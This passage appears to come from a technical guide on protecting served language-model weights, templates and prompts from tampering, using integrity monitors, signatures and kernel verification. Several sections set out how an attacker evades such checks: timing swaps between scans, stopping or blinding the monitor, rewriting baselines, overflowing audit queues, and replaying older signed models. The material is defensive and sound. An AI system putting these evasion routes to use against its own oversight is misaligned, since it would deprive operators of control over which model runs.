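Both programs normally build the baseline from whatever is on the machine, so a model replaced before the first scan is recorded as good. The Wazuh 5.0 agent scans at every start "to create the baseline", and by default its first scan raises no immediate alerts. Operators should therefore also test whether a change made while the agent is stopped produces an alert after a restart.

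If a system ships as one image, that image is a better source for the baseline. An administrator can mount the approved image on a separate machine and build the baseline there, using an AIDE option that strips the mount point from each file name. Inode numbers and dates will differ on the real server, so the comparison has to use permissions, ownership, sizes and digests. The release record already contains the approved digest for the weights, and the operator can check that the baseline contains it too.

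### What to watch besides the weights

In the NemoClaw attack, the researchers changed only the chat template, so checking a digest of the weights would not have detected the change. The table lists the other files on the example server that determine which model answers or how it answers.

| Item | Usual location | In Wazuh's default directories? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and chat template | `/srv/model` | No |
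| Adapters | `/srv/model` or a directory of their own | No |
| System prompt | A settings file, or a database | Only if it is a file under `/etc` |
| `model.service` and its overrides | `/etc/systemd/system`, `/run/systemd/system`, `/usr/lib/systemd/system` | Only the files under `/etc` |
| Serving program and its libraries | `/usr/bin`, `/usr/lib`, `/opt` | Only the files in `/usr/bin` |
| Kernel and graphics drivers | `/boot`, `/usr/lib/modules` | No |
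| The monitor's program and settings | For Wazuh, `/var/ossec` | No |

The monitor has to watch the whole adapter directory, because the likely attack adds a file that has no baseline entry. It has to watch the whole directory of `model.service` overrides for the same reason.

For the chat template and the system prompt, knowing what changed matters as much as knowing that something changed. Wazuh can include the altered lines of a text file in its alert, with a default file-size limit of 50 MB. This sends the text to the manager, and anyone who reads alerts can see it, so an organisation with a confidential prompt may prefer to turn this off for that file. If the prompt is in a database, file monitoring is of little use because the database's files change with every transaction and the digest doesn't show which record changed.

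Libraries produce the most noise. A Python environment for serving models can hold tens of thousands of files, which uses up much of Wazuh's file limit, and every upgrade changes many of them. On a read-only system, the program and its libraries change only when the administrator installs a new image, so any other change is suspicious.

### The cost of a scan and the chance of a catch

At 125 MiB per second, a standard rate for some cloud disks, reading 140 GB takes 140 × 10⁹ ÷ (125 × 2²⁰) ≈ 1,068 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Scanning twice a day keeps the disk busy for 36 minutes a day, and scanning hourly keeps it busy for about seven hours. Wazuh has a setting that limits how many files it scans per second, but this doesn't spread out the reading of a single very large file.

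With a fast enough disk, the processor becomes the bottleneck. If one core computes SHA3-256 at a plausible 500 MB per second, the check takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds. AIDE uses one worker thread by default, but more should help if the model is split across several files.

The interval between scans matters more than how long each scan takes. Suppose near-instant scans run every *T* hours, at times the attacker cannot predict. The wait from a model swap to the next scan is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* hours. A scan detects a swap lasting *d* hours if that wait is shorter than *d*, so the probability of detection is *d*/*T* when *d* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise.

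| How long the wrong file is in place | Scan every 12 hours | Scan every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 100% |
| 12 hours or more | 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, periodic scans are certain to detect a wrong file that an attacker leaves in place, and 12-hour scans detect it after six hours on average. The default schedule is very unlikely to detect a brief swap.

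A real scan of 18 minutes is slightly more likely to catch a ten-minute swap if the attacker's edits are scattered through the file, because the monitor only has to read one altered block. The chance of detection rises to about (10 + 18)/720, or 3.9%. If the edit affects a single block, the chance stays at 1.4%.

The serving program reads the weights into memory when it starts. If an attacker swaps in a replacement file before then and restores the approved file after the weights have loaded, the server keeps using the replacement until it is restarted, while all later scans will read the approved file. The swap may need less than ten minutes, because a Linux program that has opened a file can keep reading it after someone puts another file under the same name.

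Operators can reduce this risk by logging every start of `model.service`. The example server loads weights into memory only when the service starts, so an unexplained restart deserves investigation even when every digest matches. After an alert about the weights, operators should restore the approved file and then restart the service, since restoring the file alone leaves the wrong model running.

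The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the scans. With a fixed 12-hour interval, anyone who has noticed one scan knows when to expect the next and can avoid it. Random waits that follow an exponential distribution with mean *T* prevent this, because past scans then give no information about future ones. The chance of catching a swap becomes 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). For a ten-minute swap this is still 1.4%. For a 12-hour swap it falls from 100% to 63%, because some of the random waits are longer than 12 hours.

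### Cheaper checks

A monitor can check a file's size and dates every minute because reading them takes far less than a second. Kim and Spafford similarly suggest running a quick checksum every hour and strong digests once a day.

File size is almost useless for detecting replaced weights, because retraining the approved model and saving it in the same format produces a file of the same size. The modification time is not much better, since a file's owner can set it to any value with an ordinary command. Lehti and colleagues note that some rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intrusion, make it trivial to forge dates and sizes.

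The change time is more useful. The kernel updates it whenever a file's contents or attributes change, and ordinary accounts cannot choose its value. If the service account can write to the model directory, as it often can, checking the change time and inode number every minute would expose most edits from that account. This check gives little protection against root. Kim and Spafford describe how root can bypass the file system by writing directly to the raw disk, altering a file's contents without changing its size or timestamps. Root can also set the system clock back before making a change.

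A monitor could also check the contents of a random sample of blocks against a Merkle tree. Retraining alters almost every block of the file, so a few reads would reveal it. If a smaller edit alters a fraction *f* of the blocks, *n* random reads find at least one altered block with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the blocks differ, 300 reads have a 95% chance of finding one and read only 1.2 MB. An edit to one block out of 34 million would almost certainly go undetected, so full scans remain necessary.

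### Monitoring events as they happen

An event-driven monitor registers with the kernel to be notified whenever a program accesses a watched file. Linux offers several ways to do this.

Inotify, the simplest option, lets a program register directories to watch. The kernel then reports when a file there is created, written, renamed or deleted, but not who did it. Inotify misses changes that another machine makes on a shared network drive. It can also miss writes through memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if it were part of the program's own memory. Wazuh's real-time mode uses inotify on Linux.

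Fanotify can monitor a whole file system with one request and identifies the process that triggered each event. It can also hold an attempt to open a file until the monitoring program allows it, so the program can prevent access as well as detect it. Like inotify, it misses writes made through memory mapping.

The Linux audit system records selected operations, along with the user and program that performed them. In an example from Wazuh's *Advanced settings*, a user called smith edits a system file with root privileges, and the alert lists smith, root and the text editor. Linux assigns the login identity when someone signs in, and every program they start inherits it, even after they switch to root. An operator can use this to tell an administrator's manual edit from a change by the deployment tool.

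eBPF lets administrators run small, restricted programs inside the kernel. Wazuh's eBPF mode needs Linux 5.8 or later and detects events faster than its audit mode. The kernel functions it hooks cover the creation of files, changes to their attributes and their removal. The write operation itself isn't on the list, so an operator should test whether the agent reports an edit in the middle of an existing weights file.

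*File Integrity Monitoring*, a page about the eBPF-based security tool Tetragon, argues that periodic scans often miss rapid changes and that inotify scales poorly to large numbers of files. Tetragon's developers stand to benefit from that comparison, but the probabilities above support the claim about periodic scans.

A monitor that receives file events still has to read a changed file to check its contents. Elastic's *File Integrity Module*, which documents an older version of another monitor, describes how the module receives a notification, reads the file's details and then computes a digest of the contents. For the example weights, it could take another 18 minutes to find out whether the new bytes differ from the approved ones. Operators don't have to wait for the result, because nobody should write to `/srv/model` between releases and the write alone justifies an alert.

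A monitor can also lose events. Wazuh's audit queue holds 16,384 events by default, and a burst of activity can overflow it. If the change is still on the disk at the next scheduled scan, the scan produces the missing alert, but without the user's name. An attacker who can create many events in a watched directory could therefore overflow the queue, replace a model and restore the original before the next scan without being detected. Running both kinds of monitoring makes sense because event monitoring is faster and scans can find changes it missed.

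### Measured results

Kim and Spafford collected reports from sites that used Tripwire. Several sites had caught intruders, others had discovered colleagues making unannounced changes, and at least one had found a failing disk. These reports show that the method can work, but they don't provide a detection rate because they include no count of the changes Tripwire missed.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) measured detection, though of a different attack. The paper's program, RE-MOAT, traces system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) while a model loads, trains or answers, and raises an alarm if the model does something that its current phase doesn't require. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier dataset, the researchers observed no missed attacks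 and no false alarms. Thirty-one attacks is a small sample, though, and even if they were representative, a tool that misses 9% of attacks would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all.

RE-MOAT looks for model files that attack the computer, such as by running hidden commands. The researchers exclude attacks on the model's predictions. A replacement with ordinary weights makes the same system calls as the approved model, so it would pass. So neither Kim and Spafford's reports nor this test shows how often a monitor catches swapped weights.

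RE-MOAT is based on the observation that model-serving programs interact with the operating system in few and predictable ways. This may still help, because an operator could raise an alert whenever the serving program opens a weights file outside the approved directory. A monitor that watches only `/srv/model` would not detect the program loading weights from elsewhere.

### How root hides a change

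Everything so far assumes that the monitor works correctly, but ordinary users have occasionally been able to interfere with one. *CVE-2025-54389* (von Haugwitz, 2025) describes a flaw that let a local user hide added or removed files from AIDE's report. Debian's *CVE-2025-54409* describes another flaw from the same period, which let a local user crash AIDE while it was printing its report. The developers fixed both, and Debian's *aide* page shows further security updates in October 2026.

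An attacker with root access to the same machine can defeat file-integrity monitoring without exploiting a flaw, most simply by stopping the agent. In Wazuh's audit mode, the agent removes its audit rule as it shuts down, so the kernel also stops recording changes for it.

The attacker can also leave the agent running and rewrite the baseline to match the replacement model. Wazuh's *How it works* says the agent's database is stored on the monitored machine, where root can write to it. Root can also rewrite AIDE's baseline if the administrator leaves it in the default location. Alternatively, root can change the settings so that the monitor skips `/srv/model`, or replace the monitoring program with one that always reports success.

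An attacker with root access can replace the model and restore the approved file before the next scan, without altering the monitor or its baseline. The attacker can also read the scan schedule from the settings, so irregular scan times give no protection if the machine stores them in advance.

The most thorough way to evade a monitor is to change the kernel. A monitor reads files through the kernel, so a modified kernel can return the approved bytes to the monitor and the replacement to the serving program. The monitor then computes the expected digest even though the serving program is loading a different model. Redirecting a path for one service has a similar effect without changing the kernel. The kernel's integrity features can restrict some of these methods, but an ordinary monitoring program cannot.

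### Baselines and alerts on another machine

The usual response is to move as much as possible out of the attacker's reach. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping the baseline on read-only media or a tightly controlled server, and AIDE can read its baseline from a remote web address. An attacker with root access to the example server then cannot change the recorded digests. But the comparison still runs on the compromised machine, where a modified copy of AIDE can ignore the baseline it downloads.

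AIDE also supports central comparison. Each server builds a fresh record of its files and sends it to a central machine, which compares it with the baseline. This protects the comparison and saves work on the servers, but the central machine still depends on each server to send accurate digests, and an attacker with root on a server can resend the old record instead.

A random challenge prevents this kind of replay. The central machine sends a fresh random number, and the server must return a digest of that number and the weights together. The central machine needs its own copy of the weights to check the answer. But a correct answer proves only that the server can read the approved file, so an attacker who keeps that file on the disk can answer every challenge while the server runs a different model.

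Wazuh's manager keeps a copy of each agent's database, but this copy isn't an independent baseline because the agent supplies its updates. The agent and manager compare checksums every 24 hours. If the checksums differ, the agent starts a recovery procedure to resynchronise the databases. The documentation treats a mismatch as a synchronisation fault and doesn't mention a security alert. An operator who wants an independent check should compare the manager's copy with the digests in the release record.

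Kim and Spafford consider it safe to let everyone read Tripwire's baseline, because nothing in it helps an intruder defeat the program. In the AIDE manual, Lehti and colleagues advise keeping even the configuration file off the monitored machine, since an intruder who reads it can find a directory that AIDE doesn't check. The manual's advice is safer, because a list of watched files also reveals what isn't watched, and large parts of a typical model server aren't.

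Alerts sent to another machine are more dependable than records fetched from the server later. If an event-driven monitor forwards an alert within a second, an attacker can't delete it afterwards, even with root on the server. Forwarding works best against the steps that lead up to root access, while the monitor can still be trusted. An attacker who already has root can stop the monitor before replacing the model.

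To cover that case, the central machine alerts someone if an agent's message, due every few minutes, doesn't arrive. It should also alert someone when a scheduled scan produces no finished report, because an agent can keep running while its scans fail, as the crash in AIDE would have allowed. These alarms catch a stopped agent, a broken network and a forgotten schedule, but not an attacker who takes the agent's keys from the disk and keeps sending messages that report no problems.

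### Scans from outside the running system

A scan from outside doesn't rely on the server's kernel or its agent. Many cloud platforms can take a snapshot of a disk, a frozen copy of its contents at one moment. The operator attaches the snapshot to a separate, trusted machine and runs the comparison there. The AIDE option for mounted images works here as well. Reading the data still takes about 18 minutes, but on a machine that isn't serving users. On physical servers, the operator can restart the machine from trusted read-only media, which interrupts service.

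Scanning the server's disk from a separate machine works even if an attacker has stopped the monitoring agent, rewritten the local baseline or made the kernel return false file contents, because the scan runs none of the attacker's software. It also detects weights that someone with root access changed by writing directly to the raw disk. If the disk is encrypted, the scanning machine needs the key, which gives an attacker another place to steal the model from.

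A snapshot captures the disk at a single moment, so the probability that it catches a short swap is again *d*/*T*, although root on the server can no longer read the schedule. The snapshot also misses anything held only in memory, including overrides in `/run`, path redirections in the running kernel, and the copy of the model that the serving program has already loaded. A hardware attacker who controls the storage system can give the scanning machine a clean copy of the disk.

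## Checking a model's digest and signature before it is served

By the time a disk scan finds a wrong model, users may already have received answers from it. If the server checks the files before the serving program reads them, it can refuse to start that program. Organisations that run containers often check their software this way, but these checks usually don't cover the model because it arrives separately and later.

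### Why checks on container images miss the model

Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods. Before it accepts a new pod, it can pass the pod's description to an admission controller, a program that approves or rejects the pod. Controllers such as Kyverno check that an approved party signed each container image named in the description. If the description gives an image's digest, the machine that later downloads the image accepts only bytes that match the digest.

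On KServe, the description normally gives only a storage address for the model, such as a path in a bucket. A start-up program called the storage initializer downloads the model after the admission controller has finished, so the controller has approved the serving program and the address, but not the weights.

An admission controller could look up the model's address and record the digest of what is there. Kliukovkin points out that the download happens after the lookup, so an attacker can change the contents in between. The recorded digest helps only if the program that downloads the model checks the bytes against it.

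KServe has four delivery paths, two of them written by Kliukovkin. Three use the standard container-image format, OCI.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | What can tie the approved reference to the bytes | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object storage or model hub (`s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://`) | Storage initializer | Only the storage initializer, which made no such check | In use; the usual choice |
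| Modelcar (`oci://`) | Container runtime, the software that runs containers on each machine | The admission controller approves a digest and the runtime enforces it | In use |
| Image volume (`oci+native://`) | Kubernetes' agent on the machine, through the runtime | The same pair | Merged into KServe |
| Image fetched by the initializer (`oci+fetch://`) | Storage initializer | Only the storage initializer | Under review |

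A modelcar is an extra container that holds the model and shares its files with the serving program. With an image volume, Kubernetes mounts the model's image directly and read-only, a feature that became stable in Kubernetes 1.36. Kliukovkin concedes that current admission controllers need custom configuration to find the reference to an image volume. The `oci+fetch://` path uses the same packaged model, but the reference reaches the pod only as an argument to the initializer, where an admission controller doesn't recognise it as an image.

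A packaged model can still have a mutable reference, such as the tag `1.0` in an example from KServe's documentation, so the operator has to add the digest or have the admission controller do it.

The image paths are also faster after the first start. In Kliukovkin's tests, a machine that had already stored a 140 GB image volume returned its first prediction in 11.7 seconds, against 40.7 minutes when the initializer downloaded the model again. The first start took about twice as long as a plain download. The 11.7 seconds can't include a fresh check of the model, because reading 140 GB from the test disk takes about 18 minutes. (The package contained a tiny working model and random filler, so the time doesn't include loading a real large model either.)

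### Hashing during the download

Kliukovkin proposed that the storage initializer check models kept in ordinary storage. KServe had already merged a feature that decrypts models at this stage, but the proposal to verify them was still under review in July 2026.

The operator would add an expected digest, a signature rule or both to the service's description. Because a model is a directory, the digest covers a list of the individual files' digests. In "enforce" mode, the pod does not start if there is a mismatch, the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. Otherwise, an attacker with write access to storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. The attacker can still cause an outage, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than running an unverified model. A "warn" mode, meant for migration, records the failure but starts the model anyway, so it gives no protection.

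Kliukovkin measured how long hashing took on one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The table gives median times.

| | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time of the 140 GB model, because the processor computes SHA-256 faster than the data arrives. A separate pass had to read the whole model from disk again, which took almost 20 minutes. The 14 GB model fitted in memory, so its second pass was quick. A 2 GB model downloaded in 1.4 seconds, too quickly for a useful comparison.

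The result should hold wherever the disk or network is the bottleneck. On a machine that can receive several gigabytes per second, a single processor core might not hash the data fast enough, and the operator would then have to hash several files in parallel. Kliukovkin did not measure signature checks, which can require requests to outside servers but take no longer for a larger model.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

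The proposed KServe check would use an existing signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works as follows:

1. The signing program computes a digest of each file in the model and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key.
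3. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. The recipient's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against a key, certificate or identity that the recipient has chosen.

On the example server, a manifest for all of `/srv/model` would cover the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which lets an attacker change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the full bundle and verifying it when the model is used prevents this attack.

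Extra files matter too, because an attacker may add an adapter without changing any other file. IBM tells users to check, before verifying one of its models, that they have not added, removed or changed any files. However, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing tool's `--ignore_unsigned_files` option skips files that are not in the manifest. An operator who turns it on to suppress an error about a stray log file also lets through any unsigned adapter.

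A publisher can sign a model with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service that doesn't require one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to the developer's or build system's login. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records it with the signature. The recipient must specify whose identity to accept. IBM's instructions, for example, require `granite.preview@ibm.com`. Without that requirement, an attacker could sign a replacement model under their own account and it would pass verification. A company can use the log to detect signatures it never authorised, but only if someone there monitors it.

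### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to offer model signing. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Google's model hub, Kaggle, that automatically signs models when their authors upload them. IBM still labels its own model signing experimental.

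Model signing has advanced further than signature checking. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's serving containers check the checksums of downloaded files automatically, but users verify signatures manually. The user finds out which model version the container uses, downloads that version to another directory and verifies the copy there. This confirms that the published version is genuine, but the container serves its own download, so serving the verified copy would give a stronger guarantee.

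The procedure also fetches NVIDIA's certificate from the catalogue's web address. Someone who controlled the catalogue's server could supply a false certificate along with a model signed to match it. An operator can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and storing it with the model server's configuration.

Red Hat's *Release Notes* introduce the Model Validation Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes. According to Kliukovkin, it adds a signature check to the start-up of pods that carry a particular label. It can't pin a digest, and it doesn't check a pod if someone forgets the label.

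### Pinning a digest or trusting a signer

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim about a model and leaves the recipient to decide which claims to trust. An operator can accept only the model with a specific digest, or any model that a trusted party has signed. The second rule allows new releases without a change on the server, but it also allows older signed releases to replace the current one.

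Suppose an organisation signs version 1 of its model in January and replaces it with version 2 in June, after finding that version 1 gives dangerous advice. An attacker with write access to the storage bucket, who kept a copy of version 1 and its signature file, puts both back. The server recomputes the digests, finds that they match the old manifest, confirms that the organisation signed it, and starts the withdrawn model. The attack doesn't require the signing key, and it also works with any other model from the same signer, such as a small one meant only for testing.

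*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tested this kind of replay against a Python library that verifies a model before loading it. As Dhekne had predicted, the library accepted an older model with its original authentication record. It rejected unsigned replacements and those authenticated with an untrusted key. The library authenticates records with a secret shared by sender and recipient, so anyone holding that secret could also approve a replacement.

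Pinning a model's digest prevents rollback to an earlier model. The operator has to update the pin at every release, but a colleague can review that change. Kliukovkin's design assumes that attackers can't edit the service description, which contains the pin. Similarly, a digest in a NixOS declaration is only reliable if attackers can't edit the configuration text.

Operators who prefer to trust a signer can restrict which of that signer's models a server accepts. Kliukovkin proposes that the server check the signed model's name and, where available, its version, but does not explain how the server should know which version is current. NVIDIA's verification command takes a directory, a signature file and a certificate, but no expected name or version, so it would apparently accept another NVIDIA model with its own signature.

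A server could also record the highest version it has accepted and reject anything lower. This fails on a newly installed server, which has no record of earlier versions. The signer could instead publish a short-lived signed statement of the current version, which servers would have to fetch regularly. Pinning is simpler for an organisation with a few servers and infrequent releases.

Neither check establishes that the model is safe. A signature is still valid if the publisher trained a backdoor into the weights or signed a model that an intruder had already altered. A digest or signature lets the organisation apply whatever confidence it gained from testing that exact version to the model it serves.

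### Signed originals and quantised copies

The developer's signature may not apply to the file that an operator serves. Many operators use a quantised model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits, for example from 16 bits per weight to about 4. Quantising produces a new file whose digest doesn't match the one in the developer's manifest. A third party often does the quantising and can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't prove that the file came from the developer's weights.

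Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether an outsider could check this by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, two had no weight file and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, which can change the rounded values.

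Little information may be missing. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published details alone. Once they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each part, they reproduced seven of the eight target files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Publishers could record these details with little effort.

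Liu and Tsai also tried a looser comparison that tolerates small rounding differences. It detected some random tampering but missed a targeted edit to the table that turns tokens into numbers for the model, so they recommend exact matching. An organisation that does its own quantisation can avoid the problem by testing the quantised file, then signing and pinning it.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

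After the weights are checked on disk, the server still has to copy them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). An attacker may change the files between the check and that copy. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes the digest after the weights have arrived in GPU memory.

An ordinary SHA-256 computation is sequential because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. It then checks a signature on the tree's top hash. In its fastest configuration, it needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for the largest model tested.

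On one workstation GPU, this arrangement ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as sequential hashing on the main processor, with the highest figure for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which modern processors accelerate with special instructions, it was at most 30 times as fast on that GPU. The largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupied 8.6 GB. The example model is 16 times larger and would have to be divided among several such GPUs, so the measured speedups may not apply to it.

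Sentry detects changes made to the weights at any point before they reach the GPU. It hashes only the weights, so the tokenizer and chat template need their own check. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the user running the verification is trustworthy, but an attacker with root access could disable the verification.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write that their framework cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they don't give a table of timings. The claim is physically possible if the model is already in main memory, since the connection they describe carries 32 GB per second and could transfer 100 GB in just over three seconds. Reading 100 GB from a disk like the one in Kliukovkin's tests, at 125 MiB per second, would still take almost 13 minutes.

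They also argue that hashing and running the model on the same chip eliminates the gap between checking the model and using it, but their sample Python code doesn't achieve this. It reads the file, hashes it on the GPU and then opens the same path again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. They list hardware attestation, which would let an outsider confirm the result, as a future capability.

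### Checking the software around the model

The same weights can behave differently under different versions of the serving software. Modelstamp, the library in Dhekne's replay test, therefore records the versions of Python and selected packages along with the model's digest. It checks both before loading the model, because files in some Python model formats can run hidden code when opened.

Dhekne tested the library on 14 combinations of saved and current software, and all the results matched the design. The library reported a change in scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored simultaneous changes to six unrelated packages. Dhekne chose the cases to test the library's rules, so the results don't measure its detection rate on real servers.

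Verifying a 1 GiB file took 3.334 seconds, or about 307 MiB per second. At that speed, the example model would take a little over seven minutes, provided the disk could read that fast. The library tracks nine packages, mostly for conventional statistics and machine learning. It does not track GPU drivers or PyTorch, which many language-model servers use. By default, a version mismatch produces a warning and the model still loads. For a language-model server, pinning the digest of the whole container or system image covers far more of the software.

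### From a verified file to a running model

Kliukovkin's design is meant to stop attackers who tamper with the model in storage or during download. It trusts the machine, the container runtime and every container in the pod. An attacker with root access is therefore outside its threat model, and could replace the verifier as easily as a file monitor.

The check also happens only once, when the pod starts, so the model could be changed between the check and its use. To reduce this risk, KServe mounts the model read-only in the serving container, which stops an attacker with the service account's access from rewriting it there. An administrator allowed to run commands inside the pod may still be able to change the files. The Model Validation Operator has a prototype mode that repeats the check while the model is served, but it has the same overhead and gaps as any periodic scan.

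Saving the result of a check can create another gap. If a server saves the result under the model's address, it might skip the check at the next start even though the contents at that address have changed. Kliukovkin would store the result under the model's digest instead. That prevents confusion between two versions, but the server still has to confirm that the files on its disk have that digest. It can hash them again at every start, or have the kernel check each block as the serving program reads it.

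## Kernel verification of every read from disk

If a server hashes its model only once, at start-up, the files could change before the serving program has finished reading them. The kernel feature dm-verity detects such changes by checking each block of a read-only volume against a Merkle tree every time the kernel reads the block from disk. Flatcar and Bottlerocket use it for their system partitions, and Android has used it since 2013 to protect phones' system software. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models on protected hardware, applies it to model weights.

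### How dm-verity builds and checks its tree

To protect the example model, an operator first packs everything in `/srv/model` into a read-only disk image, including the tokenizer, the chat template and any adapters. On a trusted machine, the tool `veritysetup` then builds the tree:

1. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a SHA-256 digest of each one, after adding a salt (a fixed extra value) in front.
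2. It packs the digests into hash blocks, also of 4,096 bytes. A digest takes up 32 bytes, so each hash block holds 128 of them.
3. It hashes the hash blocks, packs those digests in the same way, and repeats this until a single hash block remains.
4. It hashes that last block. The result is the root hash.

For 140 GB of data, the tree has four levels of hash blocks:

| Part | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
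| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 17 | 70 kB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 kB |

The hash blocks take about 1.1 GB in total, or 0.8% of the model's size. Tinfoil measured the same percentage on its own models.

When the serving program reads the weights, the kernel fetches a data block, hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the first-level hash block. It then hashes that block and compares the result with the level above, and so on up to the root hash, which it has held in memory since the operator set up the volume. It can stop at any hash block it has already checked. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the first-level hash block is already in memory for 127 out of every 128 blocks when a program reads a file from start to finish.

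Suppose an attacker with root access writes one altered block directly to the disk. The next time the kernel reads that block from disk, its digest doesn't match the stored one, and the serving program gets an input/output error. The model fails to load, so the attacker has caused an outage but hasn't replaced the model. Changing the stored digest to match only moves the mismatch up one level of the hash tree, and the attacker can't alter the root hash by writing to the disk.

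The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page also lists settings that restart or halt the machine when the kernel finds a bad block. Two other settings weaken the protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still returns it to the program. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only on the first read, so it can miss changes to the disk while the machine is running.

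This verification is only as trustworthy as the source of the root hash. The documentation states that "there is no other authenticity beyond this point", so anyone who can choose the root hash can choose the model. Tinfoil puts the hash in the kernel's start-up options, which the hardware measures for remote attestation. An operator can also sign the root hash and have the kernel verify the signature before it creates the volume.

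### What it costs to load a model this way

Tinfoil's free tool, Modelwrap, downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums and arranges them in a standard layout. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the same version and layout always produce the same root hash. Anyone who can download the weights can therefore repeat the process and compare hashes.

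Modelwrap took 4 minutes and 5 seconds to package a 183 GB model and 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package one of 554 GB. At those speeds, packaging the example model would take a little over three minutes per release.

Operators will notice the slowdown from dm-verity when a model loads. On a fast solid-state disk, with nothing cached in memory, reading the model files took about 80% longer with dm-verity. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has no further work to do and answers arrive at the usual speed. Tinfoil also reports that Linux 6.19 improves these reads by roughly 35%. If that means 35% more data per second, the extra loading time falls from 80% to about 33%. If it means 35% less time, the extra falls to 17%. The measurements come from a vendor's tests of its own product, though nothing about them looks implausible.

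The slowdown should be much smaller on a slow disk. At 125 MiB per second, the processor can hash each block before the next one arrives, so most of the extra time comes from reading the hash tree, which adds about 8 seconds to an 18-minute load.

### Single files with fs-verity

dm-verity needs a whole volume that never changes. fs-verity builds a similar tree for a single file on an ordinary writable file system, so the weights could stay in `/srv/model` without a partition of their own. It supports the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems. When a program turns it on for a file, the kernel builds the tree, stores it with the file and makes the contents read-only. After that, the kernel checks the data whenever it reads them from disk.

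The kernel can report a protected file's digest in constant time because it returns the digest it enforces instead of rereading the file. A start-up script could compare a 140 GB model with the approved digest almost instantly, whereas an ordinary hash takes 18 minutes on the example disk. Any later read of data that don't match the enforced digest will fail. The kernel's digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 value because it covers the top of the tree and the file's size, so the release record has to list it separately.

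fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name. Anyone who can write to the directory can delete the protected file and put an unprotected one in its place, and the kernel will allow programs to read the new file. The start-up script therefore has to reject any file without fs-verity. It should also keep the file open after checking it and hand that open file to the serving program, because opening the path a second time would bring back the check-to-use gap.

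The kernel can verify signatures on fs-verity digests by itself, but the documentation advises great care with this feature. Root can add trusted keys, and the feature doesn't require any file to use fs-verity.

### Signed files with IMA and EVM

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) uses rules that can cover many files. Its appraisal feature stores a hash or signature in an extended attribute, a labelled piece of data attached to each file. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, when a program opens a file covered by a rule, the kernel hashes the file, compares the result with the attribute and denies access if they don't match.

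IMA can check files that programs read as data, which makes it suitable for weights. *IMA Policy*, part of the IMA documentation, says the typical starting policy, `appraise_tcb`, covers every file that root owns, which would include the weights on the example server. But unless the kernel was built with a stricter option, this policy accepts a plain hash. The kernel updates that hash after a permitted write, so if root edits the weights in the ordinary way, IMA records the edited version as good. The operator should require a signature and keep the private key on another machine, so that any edit makes the file unreadable.

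IMA doesn't check file names either, so root can still put an older signed model at the current model's path.

The usual IMA check also reads the whole file before the program gets any data. This would take 18 minutes on the example server, which would then have to read most of the file again to load it unless it had enough memory to keep the first copy. The Linux kernel documentation describes an option for IMA rules to require a signed fs-verity digest instead, which avoids the extra pass.

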